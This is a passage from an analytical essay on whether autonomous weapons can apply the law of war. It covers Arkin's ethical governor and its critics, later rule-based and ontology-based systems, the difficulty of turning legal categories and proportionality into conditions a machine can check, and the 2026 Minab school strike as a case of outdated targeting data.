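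Exceptions aren't hard to write in logic. The prototype uses propositional logic, in which statements are true or false and combine through "and", "or" and "not", and a programmer could simply add more conditions to the formula. Defeasible deontic logic, which *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses to encode laws for robots, makes the exceptions easier to read. It marks conclusions as obligatory (O) or permitted (P) and lets one rule override another. The bell tower rule might look like this:

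- *r*₁: cultural property ⇒ O(do not attack)
- *r*₂: cultural property, military objective, no feasible alternative ⇒ P(attack)
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

The last line means that *r*₂ takes priority when both rules apply. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses similar "hedge clauses", each of which replaces the default response under a stated condition. If several conditions hold, the last clause takes priority. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also allows conditions to be partly true. Neither paper is about weapons.

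The rule *r*₂ is hard to apply because the robot has to establish that the tower makes an effective contribution to the fighting and that no alternative, such as going around it, would work. If it wrongly concludes that both are true, it destroys a bell tower that the simpler rule would have spared. Leaving out the exceptions may therefore have been sensible for a prototype, but Arkin and colleagues invented the resulting restriction, and the record should not present it as the law of war.

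### A utilitarian calculation inside a set of duties

The governor draws on two kinds of moral theory. Its prohibitions work like duties, because no military gain overrides the rule on hospitals. The governor then uses the calculation of carnage, which Arkin and colleagues describe as working "in a utilitarian manner", to choose only among strikes that the prohibitions allow.

The governor's carnage calculation is an incomplete kind of utilitarianism, since it adds up harms but not benefits. The value of destroying the target enters only through the necessity level, which the program takes as given. In the enemy commander case, the carnage figure leaves out the 50 civilians whom the bombardment would kill. Whether the robot may destroy the house depends on the commander's necessity level and on whether four civilian deaths count as low, medium or high. If the robot has correctly classified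 the commander's relatives as civilians, it cannot target them, because the governor requires an identified enemy target. These verdicts resemble those of double effect, except that the governor uses the table in place of γ.

Arkin and colleagues take this part from Walzer's principle of "double intention", a stricter version of double effect. Besides not intending to kill civilians, soldiers must try to reduce the danger to them and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. The estimator searches for ways to reduce the danger, but the search has no step in which the drone takes a greater risk, for example by flying lower to use a smaller weapon. It also counts friendly casualties in the same carnage figure as civilian ones, so depending on the weights, it could select a strike that endangers civilians to protect soldiers. This is odd in a project whose main argument was that robots don't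 need to protect themselves.

### Objections to the governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the name "ethical governor" is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but an army wants to win, and a governor that blocks attacks may get in its way. Matthias's 2011 article, *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, concludes that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

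Arkin told Communications of the ACM that armies have reasons to obey the law, including the risk of war crimes charges, troop morale and the hostility of local people. Given these reasons, "impossible" seems too strong. However, the army that wants to attack would also hold both keys, set the necessity levels and be able to switch rules off. The governor could still stop mistakes and disobedience by the people operating the robot, but it would do little against a government that had decided to fight illegally.

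Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent. The governor can refuse an attack, but only for reasons that somebody listed beforehand. Arkin could reply that he only wanted robots to break the law less often than soldiers do, which doesn't require a conscience. That reply answers the objection if the robot replaces soldiers who would have committed crimes, but it is weaker if the robot replaces a soldier who would have let the bathing man live.

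Another criticism is that Arkin confuses laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. This is partly unfair, since every record has a field for the rule's origin, but the cemetery rule does seem to contain this confusion. Matthias also worries that experimental controllers like this will regulate battlefield ethics ad hoc, without public scrutiny. The governor has an advantage over most software here because its rules are readable, so a court or parliament could examine them if the army disclosed them.

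The defence analyst Peter W. Singer, in *Robot Ethics Won't Clean Up Combat* (2012), dismissed ethical governors as "vaporware". The word is a little harsh for a working simulation, but fair for weapons. Singer lists cases from recent wars to show how hard the choices are. In one, somebody threatens to kill a farmer's family unless the farmer fires a rocket at a city. The governor's calculation would include the harm from attacking the farmer, but not the deaths in the city if the robot held fire, and none of the published rules mentions coercion. In another, an ambulance carries both wounded civilians and rocket-propelled grenades. A rule without exceptions would protect the ambulance whatever it was carrying.

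Singer adds that even officers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about such cases. Their disagreement also supports Arkin's argument, because a governor that misjudges these cases is worse than a soldier only if soldiers judge them better.

Others accept more of Arkin's argument. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls it by far the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomous weapons, and says that supporters of a ban mostly ignore the possibility of such gains. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics usually acknowledge, but he still finds something ethically wrong with such targeting. If Sparrow is right, an ethical objection would remain even if a governor applied the law perfectly.

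### Rule-based systems after the governor

Later researchers kept explicit rules but changed when and how a program checks them. One approach, the "consequence engine", simulates the outcome of each possible action and filters out unacceptable actions. *Mechanical Conscience* traces this approach to the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, and credits Louise Dennis and colleagues with ways to formally verify the decisions of such governors.

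Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School do most of the checking before the robot leaves. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) represents a mission as a graph of goals. Each goal can lead to the next in three ways: the robot succeeds, it fails permanently, or it detects that continuing would break an ethical constraint. The third outcome has its own branch because it often calls for a different response, such as consulting a commander before using lethal force.

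Software then translates the mission into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The ontology records which goals a vehicle can carry out and which impending violations it can recognise. Reasoning software can use the ontology to try to prove that no path through the mission breaks a constraint. Such a proof depends on what people put into the model. Brutzman and colleagues do not model the conditions that signal a violation. They assume that the robot can recognise those conditions, and they expect the mission plan to have resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

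The ontology language, OWL, allows for unknown facts, so it doesn't conclude that there is no hospital just because none is marked. But this also means that a restriction meant to limit what a mission contains can lead the software to infer that something previously unknown exists. The project's ethical checks were also at an early stage. The queries on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* site list a mission's goals, find the first one and look for goals that lead back to themselves. Queries to check that a mission contains the necessary ethical constraints were still future work.

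In the project's most interesting scenario, described in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the signals of a warship. In one version, robots respond immediately and attack a friendly or neutral ship, which is a war crime. In the other, their orders prevent the attack by making them wait for a human to confirm the ship's identity, which the robots would have got wrong, and to authorise lethal force.

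Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, stay closer to the law than Arkin did. Their model scores each possible attack for military advantage (*MA*) and for the well-being of civilians (*Civ*), which falls as expected harm rises. Each score is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probability. An attack must then pass five tests:

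- No other attack offers the same advantage with less civilian harm.
- The harm is proportionate to the advantage.
- No other attack has a better ratio of advantage to harm.
- The attack meets the commander's minimum goals.
- It breaks no treaty, for example by using a banned weapon.

The proportionality test passes an attack if *MA* ≤ *p* × *Civ*, where *p* is a coefficient that Zurek and colleagues leave unset. As printed, this is backwards, because the law allows more harm for a greater advantage. Suppose *p* is 2 and two attacks would do the same harm, giving each a *Civ* of 4. The attack with an advantage of 5 passes, because 5 is less than 8, while the one with an advantage of 10 fails. If an attack did four times as much harm, its *Civ* would fall to 1, yet it would still pass with an advantage of only 1. The error is easy to fix, but it would be disastrous in a weapon. It is probably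 a slip, since the accompanying text describes the rule correctly.

Combining the tests causes another problem. Only the attack with the best ratio of advantage to harm passes the third test. If that attack achieves too little to meet the commander's goals, it fails the fourth, so no attack passes all the tests, even if the second-best attack was lawful and useful.

Zurek and colleagues assume that the system can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and see scoring harm and advantage as the key difficulty. They suggest that a commander could supply the scores, or that a learning program could imitate scores given by people. They would let learned components supply the inputs but keep the legal tests explicit, so that investigators can later see why an attack passed them. Arkin's design has no such link to learned components. Civilian robotics is moving towards similar mixtures. For example,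 *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a learned risk estimate with a symbolic rule check in a robot arm.

Some military designs use encoded rules only to advise people. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant that matches sensor data with a model of the rules of engagement, then shows the operator which rules apply and which actions they allow. The operator may still notice a rule that the assistant misses.

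The software on new American combat drones includes a component in the same place in the design as the governor, but it does a different job. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes monitors that watch the autonomy software as it runs, keep it within limits that engineers have validated, and hand control back to a human when necessary. One such package, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, completed a four-hour flight test on the YFQ-42A in February 2026, while an operator on the ground gave high-level commands and could intervene at any time. The monitors make the aircraft more predictable, but the commander still makes the judgements about distinction and proportionality.

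## Turning legal categories into conditions a machine can check

A program can apply a rule against attacking civilians only if the word "civilian" is tied to data that a sensor or database can supply. In the ethical governor, this link is a single assertion, "TargetDiscriminated", and other software must determine whether it is true. The treaties provide little guidance for doing so. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain armed forces or groups, so it doesn't list features that a camera could detect.

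Some targets are easy to classify. Almost every tank in a war zone belongs to an army, so recognising a tank and telling whether it is enemy or friendly settles most of the legal question. People and buildings are harder because their status often depends on what somebody is doing and why.

### Four legal tests

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which is influential but not binding, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, to kill or injure legally protected people, or to destroy legally protected objects. It must cause this harm directly. And its purpose must be to help one side against the other.

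A camera can detect a rifle, a person digging beside a road or a truck full of ammunition, but none of these is enough to establish that a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part, while one who drives it from a factory to a port is not. The truck, crates and driver may look identical in both cases, so a robot would have to work out where the truck was going before it arrived, perhaps from its route. Even gunfire isn't conclusive, because under the guidance a civilian who shoots at marauding soldiers in self-defence is not taking part in hostilities.

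The robot would also need a record of people's past actions. A farmer who fires a rocket in the morning and is back in the fields by noon is protected from attack again, unless the farmer fights regularly for an armed group. A camera image taken at noon would not show whether the farmer fired the rocket or fights regularly for a group.

Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. A camera could detect raised hands, a dropped weapon or a white flag, but a white flag traditionally signals a wish to negotiate, and soldiers inside a vehicle can't easily show any of these signs. In January 1991, Iraqi tanks approached the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets pointing backwards. Some people took this as a sign of surrender, but the tanks then opened fire. The Pentagon later told Congress that a reversed turret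 is not a recognised sign of surrender. A program that treated it as one would have held its fire at Khafji, but ignoring it might mean killing a crew who really were giving up.

A person watching through a machine's camera can understand signals made to the machine. Later in the same war, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to a small US Navy drone, whose operators understood the gesture from the video.

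Article 41 also protects fighters who are unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. A wounded soldier who keeps shooting is still a lawful target. A sensor might look for a body lying still, with no weapon in hand and no reaction to noise, but a sleeping soldier shows the same signs and can lawfully be attacked. People also make this kind of mistake. In 2004, a US Marine in a Fallujah mosque shot a wounded, apparently unarmed man lying on the floor, and said afterwards that he had thought the man was faking.

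Buildings can gain or lose protection as their use changes. A school can become a military objective under Article 52 if an army uses it, but when in doubt, attackers must presume that a building normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Possible signs of military use include army vehicles at the gate, antennas on the roof, armed people entering and radio transmissions from inside. But an army truck outside a school may be delivering drinking water rather than mortar shells, and a soldier at the gate may be a parent collecting a child.

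Programmers could avoid some of these problems by writing conditions narrower than the law. For example, a robot might attack only the place from which its radar has just tracked a rocket launch. It would leave out most lawful targets, but would rarely have to interpret people's behaviour. It could still hit a farmer forced to fire the rocket, or a family living next to the launcher.

### Certainty scores and thresholds

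Arkin and colleagues expected the governor's sensors to be uncertain. In their design, the perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score, λ. Before each mission, somebody sets a threshold, τ, for each class. The robot may attack only if λ meets the threshold. If λ is too low, the robot can try to raise it with tactics such as moving closer. The designers did not specify how to combine the evidence into a score, though they thought the method would probably involve probabilities.

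A threshold is a natural way to implement the duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But the treaties give no figure for how much doubt is too much, and Britain reads the rule as applying only if "substantial doubt" remains. Setting τ is therefore a moral choice, much like setting γ in the doctrine of double effect. The prototype also reduces the result to yes or no, so it treats a target that barely reaches the threshold the same as one whose identity is almost certain, even when choosing a bomb.

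A high accuracy rate can be misleading if fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 20 are fighters. A classifier flags 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Of the 68 people it flags, only 19 are fighters:

19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28 percent.

So a robot that attacked everyone the classifier flagged would kill more than twice as many civilians as fighters. Its estimate of collateral damage would leave out those civilians, because the program would have counted them as enemies. The governor's later checks on civilian harm therefore can't make up for a poor classifier.

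Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of flag. The table shows the setting above and two stricter ones. The first stricter setting flags 70 percent of fighters and 0.5 percent of civilians, and the second flags 40 percent and 0.1 percent. (These rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the classifier.)

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
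|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Stricter | 14 | 6 | 5 | 74% |
| Strictest | 8 | 12 | 1 | 89% |

The first increase spares 44 civilians and misses five more fighters, which seems worthwhile. The second spares four more civilians and misses another six fighters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what those fighters would do and whether anyone else could stop them. To keep catching 19 fighters while ensuring that 95 percent of the people it flags are fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians. Its error rate for civilians would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

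The reliability of a flag depends on the surroundings as much as on the classifier. If the same classifier, at its original setting, scans a line of trenches where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, it flags 855 fighters and five civilians, so more than 99 percent of the people it flags are fighters. A threshold that is safe over the trenches would be disastrous over the town, but the governor's thresholds are fixed before the mission, and a drone can fly from one place to the other in minutes.

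The score can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose engineers train and test the classifier on pictures in which half the people are fighters. On those pictures, 95 percent of the people it flags are fighters, so the engineers might reasonably set λ at 0.95 for anyone it flags. In the town, only 28 percent of the people it flags are fighters. To correct the score, the program needs an estimate of how many of the people in the area are fighters, and armies often don't have a good one.

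A second look can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A robot that attacks only people flagged twice would then target about 18 fighters and two or three civilians. But the errors are usually related. A farmer carrying a long-handled tool that looks like a rifle will probably still appear to have one in the next frame. The second look has to supply different evidence, such as a view from another angle or one long enough to show the tool in use.

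### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner against autonomous weapons, argued that no threshold would make this approach work. A robot with cameras, infrared detectors and lasers might be able to detect that something is a human, but little more. Sharkey added that the law contains no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could translate into code, and that robots lack the common sense people use to interpret a scene.

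In the UNODA chapter, Arkin accepts that even people find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate in the fog of war, but argues that future robots may do better. They could have better sensors and be able to wait. Before firing, they could also combine information from many more sources than a person could, including distant sensors and human intelligence.

This is a reasonable answer to part of Sharkey's objection. One drone's camera can't reveal where the ammunition truck is going, but a network of drones might have followed it from the factory. The answer is weaker when the missing fact is a person's intention, such as whether the soldier means to surrender. It also assumes that the extra sources are up to date and don't all repeat the same mistake.

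Taken literally, Sharkey's claim is too strong for the machines of 2026. Software in weapons can now recognize types of vehicle, radar and even propane tank. But recognition is harder in combat, partly because the enemy is trying to hide. Matviyuk, a source in Ukraine's drone industry, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

The same report gives Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's main AI targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and newer models are probably better. The figures also don't separate missing a tank from labelling a tractor as a tank, though only the second error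 puts a farmer at risk.

Camouflage can cause drones to miss military vehicles. An army can lower the detection threshold to find more of them, but the drones will then also flag more tractors as military vehicles.

The figures measure object recognition, so they are weak evidence of how well a machine could apply the four legal tests. Better recognition will help most where the law depends on what an object is. It will help less with an ammunition truck, because identifying the truck, even perfectly, does not settle whether its driver is a lawful target.

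### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to targets people have chosen, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But the apparent mistake, an out-of-date label on a building, would also mislead an autonomous weapon with good rules.

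The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. Investigators had sent findings in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. An official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the November 3 midterm elections.

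The public therefore knows about the causes only through journalists, their unnamed sources and satellite images. According to O'Connor's summary, the press has blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

The evidence about the building is the most solid. It was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website and years of other online activity, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard. Many of the children came from families with ties to the Guard, but children are civilians whatever their parents do, as a teachers' union representative pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer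 (2026).

The target list apparently never reflected the change. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's core finding, as reported in the press, was a targeting error that came from outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not exchange information.

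Erfan (2026) gives a fuller account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article that retells a Bloomberg investigation. The analyst reportedly logged the change in 2019, in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. A 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and nobody from that staff reviewed the site before the strike.

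### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Maven's part in the strike is disputed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. This is close to what Arkin hoped robots would do. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not for Minab. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The new feature suggests such checks are possible, but doesn't show that the software caused the strike.

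The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible. She compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that hit misidentified people and killed ten civilians.

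Those earlier cases show that armies can make this sort of mistake without much help from AI, but AI may still have made a difference at Minab. O'Connor reports that the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. If 1 percent of the entries on a target list were out of date, about ten targets would be wrong on the first day and 130 over the month. Software that speeds up planning without speeding up verification could therefore increase the number of mistakes even if it introduced no errors of its own. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies current practice can make them happen faster.

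### How old data gets past a sound rule

Suppose the ethical governor had checked the strike. The database lists the building as part of a naval base, so a rule against attacking schools wouldn't protect it, just as the rule on hospitals doesn't protect an unmarked one. If the orders require attacks on Guard bases, the attack satisfies that obligation. The estimate of collateral damage includes no children, because the program treats the building as a barracks. The governor therefore allows the attack, even though every rule works as intended.

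A stricter certainty threshold might not have prevented this. The robot could be almost certain, and correct, that it had found the building in the database, but a score for matching the target doesn't measure how likely the building is to still be military. The robot would pass the last of Sari's four tasks, confirming that the object is the one on the list, after somebody had failed to judge the reliability of the information.

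One remedy is to store a date with every fact and lower its certainty as it ages. If 2 percent of listed buildings changed use each year, about 18 percent of entries that nobody had checked for ten years would be wrong. A program could treat any fact below a set level of certainty as unknown and refuse to attack until somebody checked again. This average is crude because a building with a new fence and its own entrance is much more likely to have changed use than a neighboring building without them. The program should also treat such changes as reasons to recheck, which requires someone to compare old and new images and a way to update the target list with the result.

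A more capable weapon could also examine the site on arrival. One that recognised a playground might have called off the attack, which is probably the best argument for Arkin's side in the Minab case. But this check works only if a programmer has let camera images override the database and has decided how much evidence that takes. If a few painted lines are enough, an enemy can protect a barracks by painting a soccer pitch beside it, but if the robot requires more, it may attack a real school.

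Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The website and the satellite images support this, because one person with an internet connection could probably have found the school. The US and Israel chose the date and pace of the attack, which would weaken any Pentagon argument that checking 1,000 sites this thoroughly in a day was not feasible.

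An army also needs to know how often its targeting data is wrong before it can set sensible thresholds. That requires checking what each strike hit and which software helped select the target. When asked about a February 2024 strike that had killed a civilian, a US military spokesperson told Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning.

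## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

A robot that has correctly identified an enemy tank may still have to hold its fire because of civilians living nearby. The lawyer Elliot Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, regards the proportionality rule as fundamentally utilitarian but thinks it is very unclear how a weapon could apply it.

The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) divides a proportionality judgement into three steps: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive. A commander can rely on a damage estimate made by another person or a program, so a program that could do only one of the steps would still be useful.

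### Estimating the damage

Damage estimation is the easiest step to automate. Zając calls it "physics, not ethics". Whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would bring down the apartment building next to it depends on the bomb, the distance and the walls. Armies already use software for this. According to Defense Daily, US planners used a program called DCiDE, which the Pentagon later built into a more automated tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine.

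The details of the US method for estimating collateral damage are classified, but the military lawyer J. D. Wright summarises its five levels in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*. Planners first confirm that the target is valid and make a rough estimate for all conventional weapons. They then refine the estimate for precision-guided weapons, for particular weapons and ways of using them, and for the types of building nearby. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, when some collateral damage is unavoidable.

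Predicting how many civilians a bomb will kill requires knowing who is in the building, as well as the bomb's physical effects. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that planners took their population figures from an old census. On March 17, 2017, US forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. More than 100 civilians died, and the Pentagon's report found that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would otherwise have refused to approve it. A robot with a perfect model of the bomb, but the same information about the building, would have made the same mistake.

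Armies could find such errors by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones. Garlasco said the Pentagon had not done this in the more than 20 years he had worked on the subject. Larry Lewis, the civilian harm specialist, has observed differences between predicted and actual damage and wants the Pentagon to calibrate its tools. The Pentagon replied that it is generally not practical to measure how well one tool reduces casualties, since so many other things affect them. Lewis's position is more convincing, because an unchecked model could be wrong by a factor of two or ten without anyone noticing. Armies would then forgo lawful attacks when the model overestimated deaths, and kill more people than they expected when it underestimated them.

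### Deaths from a power cut

Suppose the strike on the bridge also damages a power plant, and a city loses electricity for several days. Some people die of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. Zając, who gives this example, thinks attackers are morally bound to count these deaths. The law is less clear. Wright reports that a group of legal experts convened at Harvard couldn't agree whether attackers must count indirect effects, though they agreed to leave out remote or unforeseen ones. Wright would count the indirect effects that the attacker foresees.

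Zając thinks the problem of indirect civilian deaths is easy to solve for autonomous weapons. Power plants, waterworks and hospitals rarely move, so military staff can list them in a database and restrict attacks on or near them. That would prevent many indirect deaths, but an absolute restriction would also prevent the robot from carrying out some lawful attacks. If a large enough military advantage can override the restriction, the robot still needs an estimate of how many people would die indirectly, for example from a power cut, and the database doesn't provide one.

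A simple formula would multiply the number of people without power by the extra deaths per person per day and by the length of the power cut. In an invented example, 200,000 people lose power, which causes one extra death per 100,000 people each day, or two deaths a day. A four-day power cut would then kill eight people and a 30-day one would kill 60. The multiplication is easy, but the length of the power cut depends on whether the city has spare transformers and whether another aircraft is about to bomb the repair depot, neither of which a drone's camera can detect.

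The death toll from several strikes on a power grid also can't be estimated by adding up the deaths each strike would cause on its own. If two lines supply a hospital, cutting the first may kill nobody, while then cutting the second may kill every patient on a ventilator. A program can estimate the effect of the second strike only if it has a record of the first. Programmers can encode indirect deaths, but the estimates will often be very uncertain. They should still include these estimates, because leaving them out has the same effect as setting them to zero.

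### What an attack is worth

The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I limits military advantage to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces. Even so, the value of a target depends on the attacker's plans. In an example from Zając, a single tank blocks a road. Destroying the tank is very valuable if the commander has chosen that road for a major offensive, but it hardly matters if the commander has chosen another road. A better sensor wouldn't help a robot distinguish the two situations, because the tank is the same in both.

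An army could load its plans into the robot, but might not want to risk the enemy capturing them. The plans could also change after the robot lost contact. Better planning software might help work out how much one tank matters to an offensive, but somebody would still have to specify the offensive's purpose.

Zając points out that a tank crew may fire at an enemy tank because it might kill them, or because an $80,000 missile is a good price for destroying a tank worth millions. The crew rarely know how the shot will affect the war, so they rely on their superiors to decide which targets are important. A robot could likewise use a value that a commander had set in advance. But a soldier who found that a flood had washed away the road the tank needed would probably realise that the tank no longer mattered, whereas a robot would have to detect the flood and connect it to the tank's value.

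Commentators also disagree about whose valuation counts. Some lawyers would use the attacking commander's own valuation if it is made in good faith. Wright accepts the commander's good-faith estimates of harm and advantage, but would ask whether a reasonable commander could have struck the same balance between them. Zając would apply the reasonable-commander test to the advantage as well, since commanders can overvalue a useless position or an outdated enemy weapon. A programmer has to choose between these standards. If the software accepts whatever value a commander enters, an honest but foolish valuation of a hill could justify killing the people who live on it.

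### No common unit

Even if a robot could predict with certainty that an attack would kill two civilians and open a road, its program would still need a way to decide how many deaths the road was worth. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit can measure them both. Civilian harm is itself a mixture of such values. Zając asks whether it is better to maim five people than to kill one, and how many homeless families are as bad as one death. Most people would think it insane to say that making seven families homeless is acceptable to save a life but making eight homeless is not, yet a program has to return an answer in both cases.

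An exact limit can be reasonable even when cases just above and below it hardly differ. Speed limits are exact, although driving slightly above one is hardly more dangerous than driving slightly below it. The bigger problem is that reasonable limits can differ tenfold. Zając thinks that saving Notre-Dame cathedral from destruction might be worth one life or ten, depending on whom you ask, though a thousand would clearly be too many.

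People disagree about how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage even when both are measured in deaths. Zając imagines an attack that would kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians, with no other military benefit, and suggests that it might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting but usually not elsewhere, because the ratio of civilian to enemy deaths is normally higher in cities. This is a strange standard to put into a robot, since it would allow more civilian deaths in wars where armies already kill more civilians, though it may describe how people judge such attacks.

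### Proposed standards

The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives the lives of a country's own soldiers and those of enemy civilians roughly equal weight. He thinks a country may value its soldiers' lives more because they are its citizens, but that this is roughly offset because soldiers have accepted a risk of death that enemy civilians have not. An attack may therefore kill about as many enemy civilians as it saves soldiers. In his view, killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers isn't necessarily wrong, but killing significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is.

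Zając applies Hurka's rate to a real case. An American captain was under fire and had two wounded men. After trying other ways to get the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and child were inside, and killed them both. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, the captain traded two lives for two, which the rate allows. If two mothers with two children each had been inside, the trade would have been six lives for two, and the captain would have had to find another way or let the men die.

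A program could easily apply Hurka's rate if it were given the number of soldiers an attack would save, but Zając notes that commanders can rarely estimate this. The rate also gives no weight to the robot's own survival, so a robot under fire would not be allowed to kill a bystander to save itself. Not everyone accepts the rate. The philosopher Jeff McMahan reports that many commentators on recent wars think the United States and its allies have become too concerned to avoid harming civilians and have lost soldiers as a result, although McMahan thinks that NATO and Israel deserved criticism for how they fought two of their wars.

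Wright avoids exchange rates by sorting both harm and advantage into three levels:

| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? |

The question mark is Wright's. The Harvard experts thought a large enough military advantage could justify extensive civilian harm, but according to the ICRC's commentary, nothing can. Wright would favour the civilians when in doubt, and in a counterinsurgency would have commanders hold fire whenever the levels of civilian harm and military advantage match.

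A footnote suggests that armies could define the levels of harm by numbers, for example 0–1 casualties as marginal, 2–4 as moderate and five or more as substantial. In Wright's example, 35 enemy soldiers with a tank and four armoured vehicles are blocking a bridge, and an air strike on them would kill or seriously wound between four and nine people in an apartment building. If opening the bridge is a moderate advantage, these thresholds make the strike proportionate with four casualties and excessive with five, and the estimate isn't precise enough to tell which applies. Five casualties and 500 would also both count as "substantial". Zając objects that the matrix only moves the vagueness from "excessive" to "marginal", "moderate" and "substantial", and makes the same objection to the table in Arkin's governor.

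Some attacks are clearly excessive, such as bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city, and others clearly aren't, such as bombing an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field. Writing in Just Security, the legal philosopher Adil Haque accepts that many attacks fall between such clear cases and argues that soldiers must not carry them out.

Haque's main argument compares two kinds of doubt. In the first case, attackers can't tell whether the people near a target are civilians, but if they are, their deaths would be excessive. The law requires the attackers to presume that these people are civilians and hold fire. In the second case, the attackers know that the people are civilians but can't tell whether their deaths would be excessive. Haque thinks it would be illogical to forbid the first attack, which may kill no civilians, and allow the second, which certainly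 will. Some lawyers read the law the other way. Yoram Dinstein, whom Zając quotes, holds that an attack is excessive only if there is no doubt that it is disproportionate.

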